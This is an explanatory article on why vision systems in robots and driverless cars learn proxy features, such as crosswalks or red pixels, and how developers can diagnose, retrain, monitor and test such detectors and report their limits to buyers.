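Press accounts of the documents suggest that the software used nearness to a crosswalk as something like a proxy for being a pedestrian. NBC Boston quoted one document as stating that the car couldn't classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quoted another as stating that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB's slightly different technical description, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could predict their path from their speed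 if it kept detecting them as pedestrians.

If the classifier did require a crosswalk, it was using location as a proxy for a person, much as a classifier can use grass as a proxy for a cow. But the documents don't show that the software learned this rule from data. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, and the wording about the design suggests a gap in their planning.

Uber later changed the path prediction and the braking. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told the NTSB its new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own assessment of a scene its engineers already knew about.

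### A produce plant, emergency lights and school buses

In November 2023, an industrial robot at a produce plant in South Korea seized a worker and crushed him against a conveyor belt. News reports said it had mistaken him for a box of vegetables, but they did not establish what caused the arm to move. The robot may have relied on a learned proxy, which would make this a syntactic failure, but a robot programmed to grip whatever interrupts a light beam could make the same mistake without any learned perception.

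Flashing emergency lights might cause errors in a camera-based driver-assistance system, since they change the colour and brightness of a scene several times a second. In 2021, the US regulator opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. The scenes also contained stationary vehicles, which driver-assistance systems of the time often handled badly, and the drivers were not always attentive. The lights are a plausible cause, but we can't separate their effect from that of the other factors in these crashes.

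A system can also fail because it doesn't recognise flashing lights. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, describes a hypothetical driverless car without the training or sensors to distinguish an ambulance with flashing red lights from a big white car. It drives on in both cases, though it should pull over for the ambulance. If the two vehicles produce the same input, the car has to treat them alike, as with the two shirts whose pixels match.

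School buses pose a similar problem on real roads. In December 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, issued a software recall after its cars had passed stopped school buses in the United States. A car has to recognise the bus's signals as well as the bus, because traffic has to stop only when the signals are displayed. It could fail by missing the lights and the stop sign on the bus's side, or by detecting them and still planning to drive on. Only the first would be a syntactic failure, and we can't tell from the recall alone whether a learned proxy was involved.

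### When every object is identified correctly

A machine can also act wrongly even when its detector has labelled everything correctly. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, give two examples from Tesla cars. One braked for a picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard. Another followed a truck carrying traffic lights that were not in use, and its display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car.

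Elhafsi and colleagues call such scenes *semantic anomalies*, meaning unusual combinations of things that are each familiar from training. The detector has learned about stop signs and billboards, and the sign in the picture does look like a stop sign, but the detector wrongly treats it as a sign that applies to this road. They note that common driving datasets don't distinguish working traffic lights from those a driver should ignore, so training on them doesn't teach a detector the difference.

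The warehouse cart would have the same problem with a worker in a red shirt behind a fixed glass wall. The detector would correctly detect a red shirt on a real person, but the cart would not need to slow down. More photographs of shirts under coloured lamps would not help, and neither would measuring the detector's confidence, which could rightly be high.

The researchers built driving scenes in a simulator, including 16 with a stop sign on a billboard or poster and 18 with a truck carrying a traffic light. They used a standard detector to find signs and lights, and a simple planner that stopped the car at the point on its route nearest to a detected stop sign. They report that all the edge cases made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway. False alarms can therefore be as dangerous as misses when other drivers don't expect the car to stop. The planner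 had no rule for rejecting a sign because of its surroundings, so the result doesn't show how often real cars would stop.

Whether a failure is syntactic depends on what the designers wanted the system to detect. Smart and colleagues count detecting a face on a poster as a syntactic failure, because the robot should find people and has found a picture of one. By the same reasoning, detecting a picture of a stop sign on a billboard would be a syntactic failure too. The unused traffic lights on the truck are more clearly a semantic failure in Smart and colleagues' scheme, because they are real traffic lights and only their situation makes them irrelevant. The fault is in translating "obey traffic lights" into software without the condition that the lights must be controlling the road.

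People can also provoke either kind of confusion on purpose, once they know which features a system responds to.

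## How can a detector be made to learn the intended concept?

Once developers know which feature a detector responds to, they can improve it by collecting pictures in which that feature gives the wrong answer. Stojnić and colleagues distinguish remedies that change the training data from those that change the training itself. The red-shirt detector may also need better sensors, because some pictures in which its feature gives the wrong answer look exactly like ordinary ones.

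### Adding counterexamples

The correctly labelled apple pictures that Smart and colleagues would add to the training data are *counterexamples*. Such pictures rule out some wrong rules, but others may still fit. Suppose the developer starts with daylight pictures of people in red and white shirts, all facing the camera, and adds one kind of picture at a time:

| Picture added | Correct answer | Rule it rules out | A wrong rule that still fits |
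|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on the far side of the room | No | Any red | Red region |
| Apple close to the camera | No | Red region | Red figure |
| Dummy draped in red cloth | No | Red figure | Red figure with a face |
| White shirt, red lamp | No | Red figure with a face | Red figure with a face, unless the wall is red |
| Red shirt, red lamp | Yes | Red figure with a face, unless the wall is red | A rule that allows for red lamps only |

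The last rule still misses a red shirt under a blue lamp. The dummy alone would have ruled out "any red", "red region" and "red figure", so a developer learns most from pictures that differ in only one respect from a picture of a real red shirt.

A developer can't photograph every case. Eight lamp colours, ten shirt colours, five rooms and a choice of person, dummy or poster make 1,200 combinations, and three levels of brightness raise the total to 3,600. A network that learns a general rule doesn't need to be trained on them all, but the developer can't tell from the training pictures whether the network has learned such a rule.

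A handful of pictures of each kind may also be too few. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which has 4,795 training pictures, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. It had apparently memorised the exceptions and still used the background for other pictures.

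Counterexamples can also introduce a new confound. If the developer takes all the red-lamp pictures in one room and they all show white shirts, the network can learn to answer "no" whenever it recognises the room. The developer should therefore also photograph red shirts in that room with the same camera.

### Changing the lamp instead of the shirt

Developers can produce more varied pictures by altering the ones they have, which is called *augmentation*. A common kind changes colours at random so that the network relies on them less. That makes sense for a car detector, but a red-shirt detector needs to recognise red.

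Shifting the hue by a third of the colour wheel turns a red shirt (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) green (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), but its label is still "red shirt". If these shifts make every hue equally likely, colour no longer predicts the label. The network can then do better than guessing only by using other proxies, such as the football ground behind the red shirts. Removing colour has the same effect. If grey is the average of the three channels, a red shirt and a medium-grey one both become 0.37.

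*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that several standard training penalties on a model's parameters often suppress the causal features along with the shortcuts.

A better version changes the lamp and leaves the cloth alone. By the product rule, a program can simulate a new lamp by multiplying every pixel in the picture by the new illuminant divided by the old one. To turn a white lamp (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) into a red one (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), it multiplies by (1, 0.11, 0.11). The label stays the same, because the shirt has not changed:

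| Scene | Shirt | White wall | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red shirt, white lamp | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) | (0.81, 0.81, 0.81) | Yes |
| Red shirt, simulated red lamp | (0.81, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) | Yes |
| White shirt, white lamp | (0.81, 0.81, 0.81) | (0.81, 0.81, 0.81) | No |
| White shirt, simulated red lamp | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) | No |

The first and last rows have the same shirt pixels but opposite labels, so the network must also use the wall. Comparing the shirt with the wall works in all four rows because the lamp's colour cancels out of the ratio. If the shirt fills the frame, the program produces identical pictures with opposite labels. The network then minimises its loss by giving an intermediate probability, which is the right answer when the picture contains no clue to the lamp's colour.

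The simulation has to imitate what the camera does. The multiplication works on linear sensor values, so the program must first undo the brightness curve in the picture file. If the camera corrects white balance before the detector receives the picture, the program should apply the same correction after changing the lamp. The simulated dark pixels will have too little noise, because multiplying by 0.11 shrinks the noise along with the signal. One multiplier for the whole picture can't simulate a room with daylight on one side and a red lamp on the other.

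The main argument for this method is the product rule. Tong and colleagues' artificial recordings for robot arms improved performance in new light, but they also changed the background and improved performance in the familiar scene, so they don't isolate the effect of the lamp.

### Training for the worst group

Plain training minimises the average loss, so rare cases have little effect. Suppose 1,000 pictures consist of 490 red shirts with red pixels, 490 shirts of other colours without red pixels, ten white shirts under a red lamp and ten red shirts under a blue lamp. A detector that relies on red pixels is right on 98% of the pictures but wrong on every picture in the last two groups. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

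Sagawa and colleagues train for the worst group directly:

minimise over θ: max_g (average loss of θ on group g)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and each group g combines a label with a value of the proxy. During training, the program gives more weight to groups with a high loss. In the example, it would soon give the most weight to the twenty pictures taken under coloured lamps.

A large network can defeat this method by memorising. Once it classifies every training picture correctly, its loss is close to zero in every group, so the worst group no longer drives further learning. The researchers therefore added either a strong penalty on large parameters or an early stop to training. They used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the proxy. Each cell gives average and worst-group accuracy on new pictures:

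| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| Plain, strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 95.8% / 37.8% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% / 84.6% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Worst-group, early stop | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

The penalty made plain training worse for the smallest groups. A network that can't memorise has to make some errors, and plain training puts them where they affect the average least.

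The method needs a group label for every training picture, so somebody must record the colour of the lamp as well as the colour of the shirt. It also can't help with a group that has no pictures. If the collection contains no white shirts under red lamps, the maximum in the formula doesn't include them.

### Rules that hold in every room

*Invariant risk minimisation* uses a different kind of label, which records where each picture comes from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from the idea that a proxy's link with the label usually varies from place to place, while the intended feature's link stays the same. They divide the data into *environments*, such as different warehouses, and look for a rule that is the best one in all of them at once. The practical version is

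minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], at w = 1

Φ is the network, which gives each picture a score, and R_e is its average loss in environment e. The number w scales all the scores. The gradient ∇_w measures how much the loss in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. It is zero only if the scores already have the best scale for that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

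The researchers tested this on a version of Colored MNIST with errors in the labels, so that the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. With the usual loss, the best score for a clue is the logarithm of the odds that it matches the label. For shape, this is ln 3 = 1.10 in both environments. For colour, it is ln 4 = 1.39 in the first and ln 9 = 2.20 in the second, so no single score suits both, and the penalty discourages using colour.

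In the test environment, colour matches the label 10% of the time. With plain training, accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1% in the test, while with the new method it fell from 70.8% to 66.9%. A plain network given only grey pictures scored 73.0% in the test, close to the 75% maximum for shape alone.

Later work found the method unreliable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided its own coloured digits into environments in two ways. The method did no better than plain training in either case, whereas a greyscale version worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructed simple environments in which the practical version of the method learns a worse rule than plain training.

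For the red-shirt detector, the environments would have to differ in how often coloured lamps appear. If a red lamp is on in 10% of the pictures from one warehouse and 20% of those from another, red pixels are a less reliable sign of a red shirt in the second, and the penalty can detect the difference. If every warehouse has only white lamps, red pixels always indicate a red shirt, so the proxy passes the test for a stable rule.

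### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the intended feature and still give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on a version of Waterbirds that contained no conflict cases. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures and 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds.

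Their remedy keeps everything the network has learned except its last layer, which combines the features into an answer. They train a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every group is equally common. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor. They compared it with other methods, and these were the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Pictures that need group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
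|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Plain training on a balanced subset | All | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Worst-group training | All | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small separate set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

A balanced subset of Waterbirds can contain at most 224 pictures, 56 from each group. With standard training, accuracy in the worst group was 14 points higher on such a subset than on all 4,795 pictures, although both networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

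Last-layer retraining works only if the earlier layers encode the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also joined pairs of small pictures, with an easy proxy on top and the intended feature below. When the proxy predicted the label perfectly, a new last layer could still recover the intended feature if the bottom picture was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out that a network can discard important attributes before the last layer, in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024). They retrain on features from all the layers and report significant improvements on several benchmarks.

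Training a new last layer on a pre-trained network is therefore more likely to correct the mistake with the apple than the one with the lamp. The network may have no feature for the cloth's colour corrected for the lamp's light, unless something in its training rewarded one. Training with the simulated lamps could reward such a feature, but only if the developer retrains more than the last layer.

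### Do special objectives beat better data?

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the retraining pictures were as unbalanced as the originals. They varied the balance of the data in both the first training and the retraining, from small groups 5% the size of the large ones to groups of equal size. Retraining clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the data from the first training. It did about as well as plain training on data with the same balance as the retraining set. The benefit therefore came mainly from the better-balanced data, although retraining needs only a small balanced set.

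Some methods produce that balance without group labels. The one that Hill and colleagues analyse weights each picture in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. White shirts under red lamps would gain weight because the first network misclassifies them. Weighting cannot help if the pictures include no such shirts. It also gives more weight to wrongly labelled pictures.

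Recent papers give reason to doubt that special training objectives help with entirely unfamiliar kinds of picture. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes the earlier finding that, under standard conditions, carefully tuned plain training matches or outperforms the prominent alternatives. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding that no method on a leading benchmark beat plain training by more than 1%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists 85.5% for plain training, 84.4% for worst-group training and 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation. It took these figures from earlier work, so they aren't a new test.

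Special training objectives do better when the developer knows the confound. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared several on three datasets. Rebalancing the data and adding a penalty that separates the features for the diagnosis from those for the confound worked best. This combination improved on the baseline by between a few percentage points and about 10%, depending on the dataset. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that its own method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets, in a comparison where every method had group labels throughout.

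These results are consistent because the methods in the sceptical tests have no information about which feature will mislead them, whereas the group labels in the other tests identify it. The developer of the red-shirt detector knows about the lamps, so the first step should be to collect or simulate balanced pictures. A special objective may then add a few points.

A method that doesn't need group labels for training may still need them for tuning. One example is Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to pictures a first network got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when developers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. On CelebA, it dropped from 81.1% to 40.6%.

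### Keeping several rules and asking a person

Those figures come from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which proposes a method called DivDis for training data with no conflict cases. DivDis learns several rules that all fit the labelled pictures but give different answers on new, unlabelled ones. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the rules disagree.

The rules share most of one network and differ in their final part, called a *head*. The loss is

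Σ_i L_i + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I_ij + λ₂ Σ_i D_i

L_i is the ordinary loss of head i on the labelled pictures. I_ij is the *mutual information* between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how well one head's answer predicts the other's. D_i grows when head i's share of "yes" answers is implausible, which prevents the head from giving every new picture the same answer.

Suppose the unlabelled pictures consist of equal numbers of red shirts under white light, white shirts under white light, white shirts under red light and red shirts under blue light. For these four groups, a head that detects red pixels outputs yes, no, yes, no, and a head that detects red cloth outputs yes, no, no, yes. They agree on half the pictures, so one head's output gives no information about the other's, and their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads would have one bit of mutual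 information. Two heads that always gave opposite outputs would also have one bit, because they would be relying on the same feature, which is why the method doesn't simply maximise disagreement. Labelling one white shirt under red light is enough to select the head that detects red cloth.

On a version of Waterbirds with no conflict cases in the labelled data, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two separately trained networks reached only 34.8%, which is consistent with the finding that copies often learn the same simple rule. DivDis with four labelled target pictures also outperformed last-layer retraining with 128. On ordinary CelebA, however, DivDis reached only 55.0%, well below Just Train Twice tuned with group labels.

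The unlabelled pictures have to contain the conflict, so the robot would need to collect some under coloured lamps. The heads may also disagree about something else. If one uses the face and the other uses red pixels, choosing the better head still leaves a wrong rule. Adding more heads makes it more likely that one is right. The person labelling the pictures must also know the colour of the cloth, because someone who labels a dim red picture by its appearance could choose the wrong head.

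### Measuring what the picture leaves out

No training method can separate two cases that produce identical pictures, but a robot can take another measurement. One option is to carry its own white lamp and take two pictures, one with the lamp on and one with it off. By the product rule, subtracting them removes the light in the room:

picture with lamp − picture without lamp = reflectance × robot's lamp

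Suppose the robot's lamp adds 0.2 in every channel. For a white shirt in a red room, the difference between the lamp-on and lamp-off images is (0.18, 0.18, 0.18), which is white. For a red shirt in a white or blue room, it is (0.18, 0.02, 0.02), which is red.

The lamp has to be strong enough, though, because noise of a few levels can hide a small difference between the two pictures. At three times the distance, the lamp's light is nine times weaker, and on a linear 8-bit scale the difference is only about (5, 5, 5) for the white shirt and (5, 1, 1) for the red one. The camera must also keep its exposure and white balance fixed between the pictures, and the person must stay in the same place.

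Other sensors help with the noun "person" instead of the modifier "red":

| Conflict case | Own white lamp | Depth sensor | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| White shirt, red lamp | Helps | No help | No help |
| Red shirt, blue lamp | Helps | No help | No help |
| Apple close to the camera | No help | Helps, by size | Helps |
| Dummy draped in red cloth | No help | No help | Helps |
| Poster of a person in a red shirt | No help | Helps, by flatness | Helps |

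A thermal camera works less well when the room is close to body temperature or the dummy is next to a heater. A second camera can show that a poster is flat or that a dummy has no face. If the same lamp lights both views, the second camera helps with colour only by showing more of the surroundings, such as a wall known to be white.

If the building's lighting controls can tell the robot which lamps are on, the detector can use this missing information as an extra input. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* analyses cases where the right answer to the same input differs between settings, as it does for the two shirts. It proves that plain training on the pooled data is then suboptimal and that a model can do better if it is also given information about the setting.

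### Why a monitor can stay silent

Developers can also add a *monitor*, a program that runs beside the detector and warns when its answer may be unreliable. A typical monitor compares the features of a new picture with those of the training pictures and warns if they are too far apart. A camera covered in mud or a room full of smoke would probably trigger a warning.

A white shirt under a red lamp may not trigger the monitor. If the monitor compares the region around the shirt, the pixels match those of a red shirt in daylight, so their distance from the training examples is zero. A monitor that compares the whole picture could detect the unusual red wall, but not if the training pictures include red walls. If the network has learned to measure only the amount of red, its features contain nothing about the wall for the monitor to compare. The detector's confidence doesn't help either, because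 it will be high when the image contains a lot of red.

Two DivDis heads could serve as a different kind of monitor. If one responds to the colour of the pixels and the other to the colour of the cloth, they disagree on this picture even if it looks familiar.

Matheson describes another approach, by researchers at MIT and Microsoft, in which the machine learns from a person who watches it work and signals when it makes a mistake. Because the machine cannot tell some situations apart, it can receive contradictory signals about what looks like one situation. If its action was right nine times out of ten, a majority vote would label that situation safe. The researchers instead use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates how reliable the signals are and can still mark the situation as a blind spot, where the machine asks a person what to do. They tested this on video games with a simulated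 person.

With the red-shirt detector, such a monitor could learn that people who look red in a certain warehouse are sometimes wearing white shirts, but it still couldn't identify which ones. If one in ten is wearing a white shirt, the robot has to ask about all ten to avoid one mistake.

The robot can also act more cautiously when the detector is unsure. If hitting a worker is 100 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the robot should slow down whenever the probability that a worker is present is above 1/101, or about 1%. But if the detector relies on red pixels, it may put that probability at 0.1% when a worker in a red shirt stands under a blue lamp, and the robot then keeps its speed. The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are still accurate under that lamp.

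A separate check avoids this dependence. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports on a Science Robotics paper that argues for safety checks at several stages of a robot system, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. Its examples mostly concern harmful instructions, but the argument applies to colour too. The cart could slow down for anything person-sized that its laser scanner detects, whatever the colour of the shirt. It would lose some time on people who don't need the protection and on stacks of boxes. A robot that must approach only people in red shirts still has to judge colour, but it can stay where it is and ask when its measurements conflict.

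## How can the fault be found before use, and who must be told?

A test set drawn from the same narrow data as the training pictures can't show whether a detector has learned "red figure" or "red garment", because a detector that had learned either would pass.

A few conflict cases in the test set hardly help, because they barely affect the average score. In a test of 10,000 pictures, wrong answers on ten conflict cases lower the score by about 0.1 percentage points, which is about as much as the score varies by chance between random samples. If one picture in 1,000 is a conflict case, a test set of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none.

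### Testing every combination

A *crossed test* combines every value of each factor with every value of the others. For the red-shirt detector, it could look like this:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | White, yellow, red, green, blue, purple | 6 |
| Brightness | Four levels from dim to bright | 4 |
| Colour of the garment | Red, orange, white, blue, grey | 5 |
| Wearer or carrier | Standing person, seated person, dummy, poster | 4 |
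| Distance | 2 m, 5 m, 10 m | 3 |

These make 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 combinations, or cells. The correct answer is "yes" in the 144 cells with a red garment on a real person. Each light colour has 24 of these among its 240 cells, so knowing the light colour doesn't help predict the correct answer. The same is true of brightness and distance.

Average accuracy is a poor summary of such a test, because a detector that always outputs "no" is right in 90% of the cells. The developer should also report worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy in the worst cell and is 0% for that detector.

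It would be much cheaper to start from one standard scene and change one factor at a time, which takes only 18 cells. But some errors appear only when two factors change together. These are the answers of the "red figure" rule for real people in three colours of shirt:

| Shirt | White lamp | Red lamp | Blue lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
| White | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
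| Blue | No | No | No |

If a developer starts with a red shirt under a white lamp and changes one factor at a time, they test only the top row and the left column. They will find the miss under the blue lamp but not the false alarm under the red lamp.

The detector also needs testing at the two levels between the dimmest and brightest, because passing at those extremes doesn't guarantee that it works in between. Grimm and colleagues contrast autonomous systems with building materials, for which engineers can set a standard by fixing the acceptable range of a property such as strength. An autonomous system that responds correctly to two examples may still respond quite differently to one that lies between them.

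### How many pictures does each cell need?

A detector that makes no errors in a cell may simply have been lucky. If its true error rate there is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no errors in 300 trials, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. One error in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Covering all 1,440 cells with 300 pictures each takes 432,000 pictures. At ten seconds per picture, that is 1,200 hours, or 150 eight-hour days.

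The trials must also be independent. Three hundred video frames of one person in one shirt give little more evidence than a single trial, so the pictures in a cell should show different people, shirts and backgrounds.

The 1% limit applies to one cell at a time. With 1,440 cells, a few will probably pass by luck even if their error rates are above 1%. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, a developer would need about 1,020 error-free pictures in each, or nearly 1.5 million altogether.

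Finding a proxy takes far fewer pictures than proving that the error rate is low, because an error caused by the lamp tends to recur throughout a cell. With five pictures per cell, the test needs 7,200. If the detector fails half the time in some cell, five independent pictures have a 3% chance of showing no failure. If it fails one time in ten, that chance is 59%. A developer could therefore start with a small test of every cell and then take hundreds of pictures in the cells that matter most. The developer has to repeat the test after retraining the detector, because the new version may fail in different cells.

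### Choosing cells by risk

Smart and colleagues accept that developers generally can't list all possible conditions, let alone test them. They write that developers usually weigh the cost of a test, or the risk of leaving it out, against the likelihood of the condition. Their example is a security robot whose test data all come from moonless Friday nights with few people about. A full moon, which changes the colours in the pictures, may confuse the person detector, and so may several people standing together. If the developer adds groups of people but records them only on moonless nights, the robot may still fail when it meets a group under a full moon, a combination that only a crossed test includes.

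The number of pictures should depend on how often a condition occurs and how much harm an error would do. If a cell accounts for E encounters a year and m errors a year are acceptable, the rule of three gives

n = 3E / m

Suppose the warehouse cart meets a worker under a blue lamp ten times a year, and its owner will accept one miss in ten years, so m = 0.1. The detector must then be tested on 300 pictures from that cell without an error. A common cell, such as white light with 2,000 encounters a year, needs 60,000 pictures for the same limit, though the ordinary test set can supply many of them. False alarms need much less testing because they do less harm here. If the owner accepts 100 needless slowdowns a year, 60 pictures are enough for a cell with 2,000 harmless encounters a year.

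Developers can also leave out conditions that the robot won't meet. If a building has only white and red lamps, 480 cells remain, but the buyer needs to know that nobody has tested the other lamp colours.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. This takes at least 6 × 5 = 30 cells, since each light colour must appear with each garment colour. The white shirt will appear under the red lamp at least once. But if the only such picture is very dim, the detector may give the right answer just because it detects no red, and the developer will miss the problem.

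### Rendered and edited pictures

Computer-generated pictures make full coverage practical, and their labels are exact because the software sets the colour of the cloth and the lamp. Grimm and colleagues suggest running much of the testing of whole robot systems in simulation, using the error rates measured for each component. They admit this isn't ideal but consider uniform coverage of the expected conditions better than nothing.

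The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the error rate for simulated pictures, not for the warehouse. If the renderer leaves out noise in dark areas or the camera's white balance, the detector may pass the simulated test and fail in the warehouse. The rule also assumes independent trials, and three hundred renderings of the same digital shirt aren't independent. The developer should therefore take real photographs in a sample of cells, including some of the strangest, and check that the detector makes the same errors on them as on the simulated versions.

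Editing real photographs keeps more of the scene's detail. Multiplying the colour channels, as in training with simulated lamps, changes the light but not the cloth. An image generator may also alter the face, the folds of the shirt or the background, and any of these could change the detector's answer. If developers use the same editing program for training and testing, the detector can learn the program's mistakes and still score well.

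### Do explanation tools find the proxy?

Instead of testing many cells, a developer might try to inspect what the detector uses. A *heat map* highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If the detector has learned to recognise a football ground, the map may highlight the grass and expose the mistake. A heat map is much less useful when the picture shows a white shirt under a red lamp. It highlights the shirt, as it should for a real red shirt, so it doesn't reveal that the detector is responding to the colour of the light rather than the cloth.

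Some saliency maps also show little about what a network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained parameters with random ones and found that some methods still produced almost the same maps.

A *concept probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the colour of the lamp, from the network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the network contains that information, but the final output may not depend on it.

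In 2022, Adebayo and others tested heat maps, concept methods and rankings of influential training pictures on networks with known proxies. The tools were ineffective when users didn't already know which proxy to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes indicated a proxy that the network didn't use. The internal measure that Gerigk and colleagues used on robot policies worked better, but it too works only for a cue that someone already suspects.

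A more direct test changes one factor and checks whether the answer changes. For red and white shirts under red and white lamps, three detectors would give these results:

| Detector responds to | Answer changes when only the lamp changes | Answer changes when only the shirt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Red cloth | 0% | 100% |
| Red pixels | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing (always "no") | 0% | 0% |

Both columns are necessary, because a detector that always outputs "no" is also unaffected by the lamp. If only one factor changes and the output changes too, that factor affected the output, which neither a heat map nor a probe can establish. In a real room, a new lamp also changes the camera's white balance, exposure and noise. The test then shows how the camera and detector perform together, which is what the buyer needs to know, but not which of them caused the error.

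Explanation tools are still useful for suggesting factors to test. If a heat map highlights the wall, the developer can repaint or cover the wall and repeat the test.

### Grouping the failures

A trial run can reveal factors nobody thought of. The robot saves the pictures it got wrong, and a program groups similar ones. A person, or a model that can describe pictures, then looks for what each group has in common, such as red light.

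The groups mean little without a comparison. Suppose 120 of 200 false alarms happened under red lamps. If red lamps lit 60% of all the pictures, we would expect that number by chance. If they lit only 2%, false alarms were more than 70 times as common per picture under red lamps as elsewhere. The robot must therefore also save a random sample of ordinary pictures.

Missed workers are harder to log than false alarms because the cart drives on. A second system, such as a laser scanner, can record cases where it detects something person-sized and the camera doesn't. The program that groups the pictures shouldn't rely on the detector's own features, which may not separate white shirts under red lamps from red shirts.

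Grouping programs miss many problems. In 2022, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their program, Domino, on 1,235 cases in which a model did badly on a known group of examples. It correctly identified the group in 36% of them. Hosseini and colleagues' method doesn't need a log of failures, but it can find only cues that a language model suggests.

Grimm and colleagues propose adding newly discovered failures to test sets that companies document and share. They compare these test sets with safety standards for cribs and car seats, which change often as new dangers are found. But a fixed public test can mislead developers, as with the braking systems that stopped for the standard dummy but not for one in reflective strips. A shared set would need new people, lamps and clothes in each edition, and some pictures that developers can't train on.

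### What developers, buyers and users must tell each other

Test results prevent accidents only if the people who choose and use the robot learn of them. Smart and colleagues distinguish developers, who build sensors and algorithms, from *procurers*, who combine them into a product for a particular job, and end-users, who work with the product. Information has to pass in both directions between these groups.

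A developer must explain how the words in an order correspond to sensor readings and thresholds. In one example, the developer tells the buyer that no detector for people in red shirts exists, only one for "red-colored, people-shaped blobs", and that it will fail under a blue light or near an apple. In her Brookings commentary, Grimm recommends a specification sheet that lists known failures in plain language. She would also replace "the robot sees an apple" with a statement that it detects an object with the appearance of an apple. For the red-shirt detector, the equivalent would be "detects a person-shaped area with a red appearance", which should prompt the buyer to ask about the lighting.

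The procurer must describe the conditions of use, including the lighting, the number of people and what the robot should ignore. It is easy to leave a condition out, as Smart and colleagues show with the example of a 2015 accident in South Korea, in which a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. They suggest that its designers may not have considered that people might sleep on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas.

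Grimm and colleagues describe how a developer and a buyer can settle such a problem for a patrol robot. The developer discloses that the robot's laser has trouble with tall, thin objects and bright daylight. The buyer can then store such objects in containers and keep the robot out of full sunlight, or the developer can add a vertical laser scanner. For the red-shirt detector, the buyer could replace the blue lamps, or the developer could add a white lamp to the robot. Tests need not demand perfection, because the developer and buyer can agree on maximum rates of misses and false alarms.

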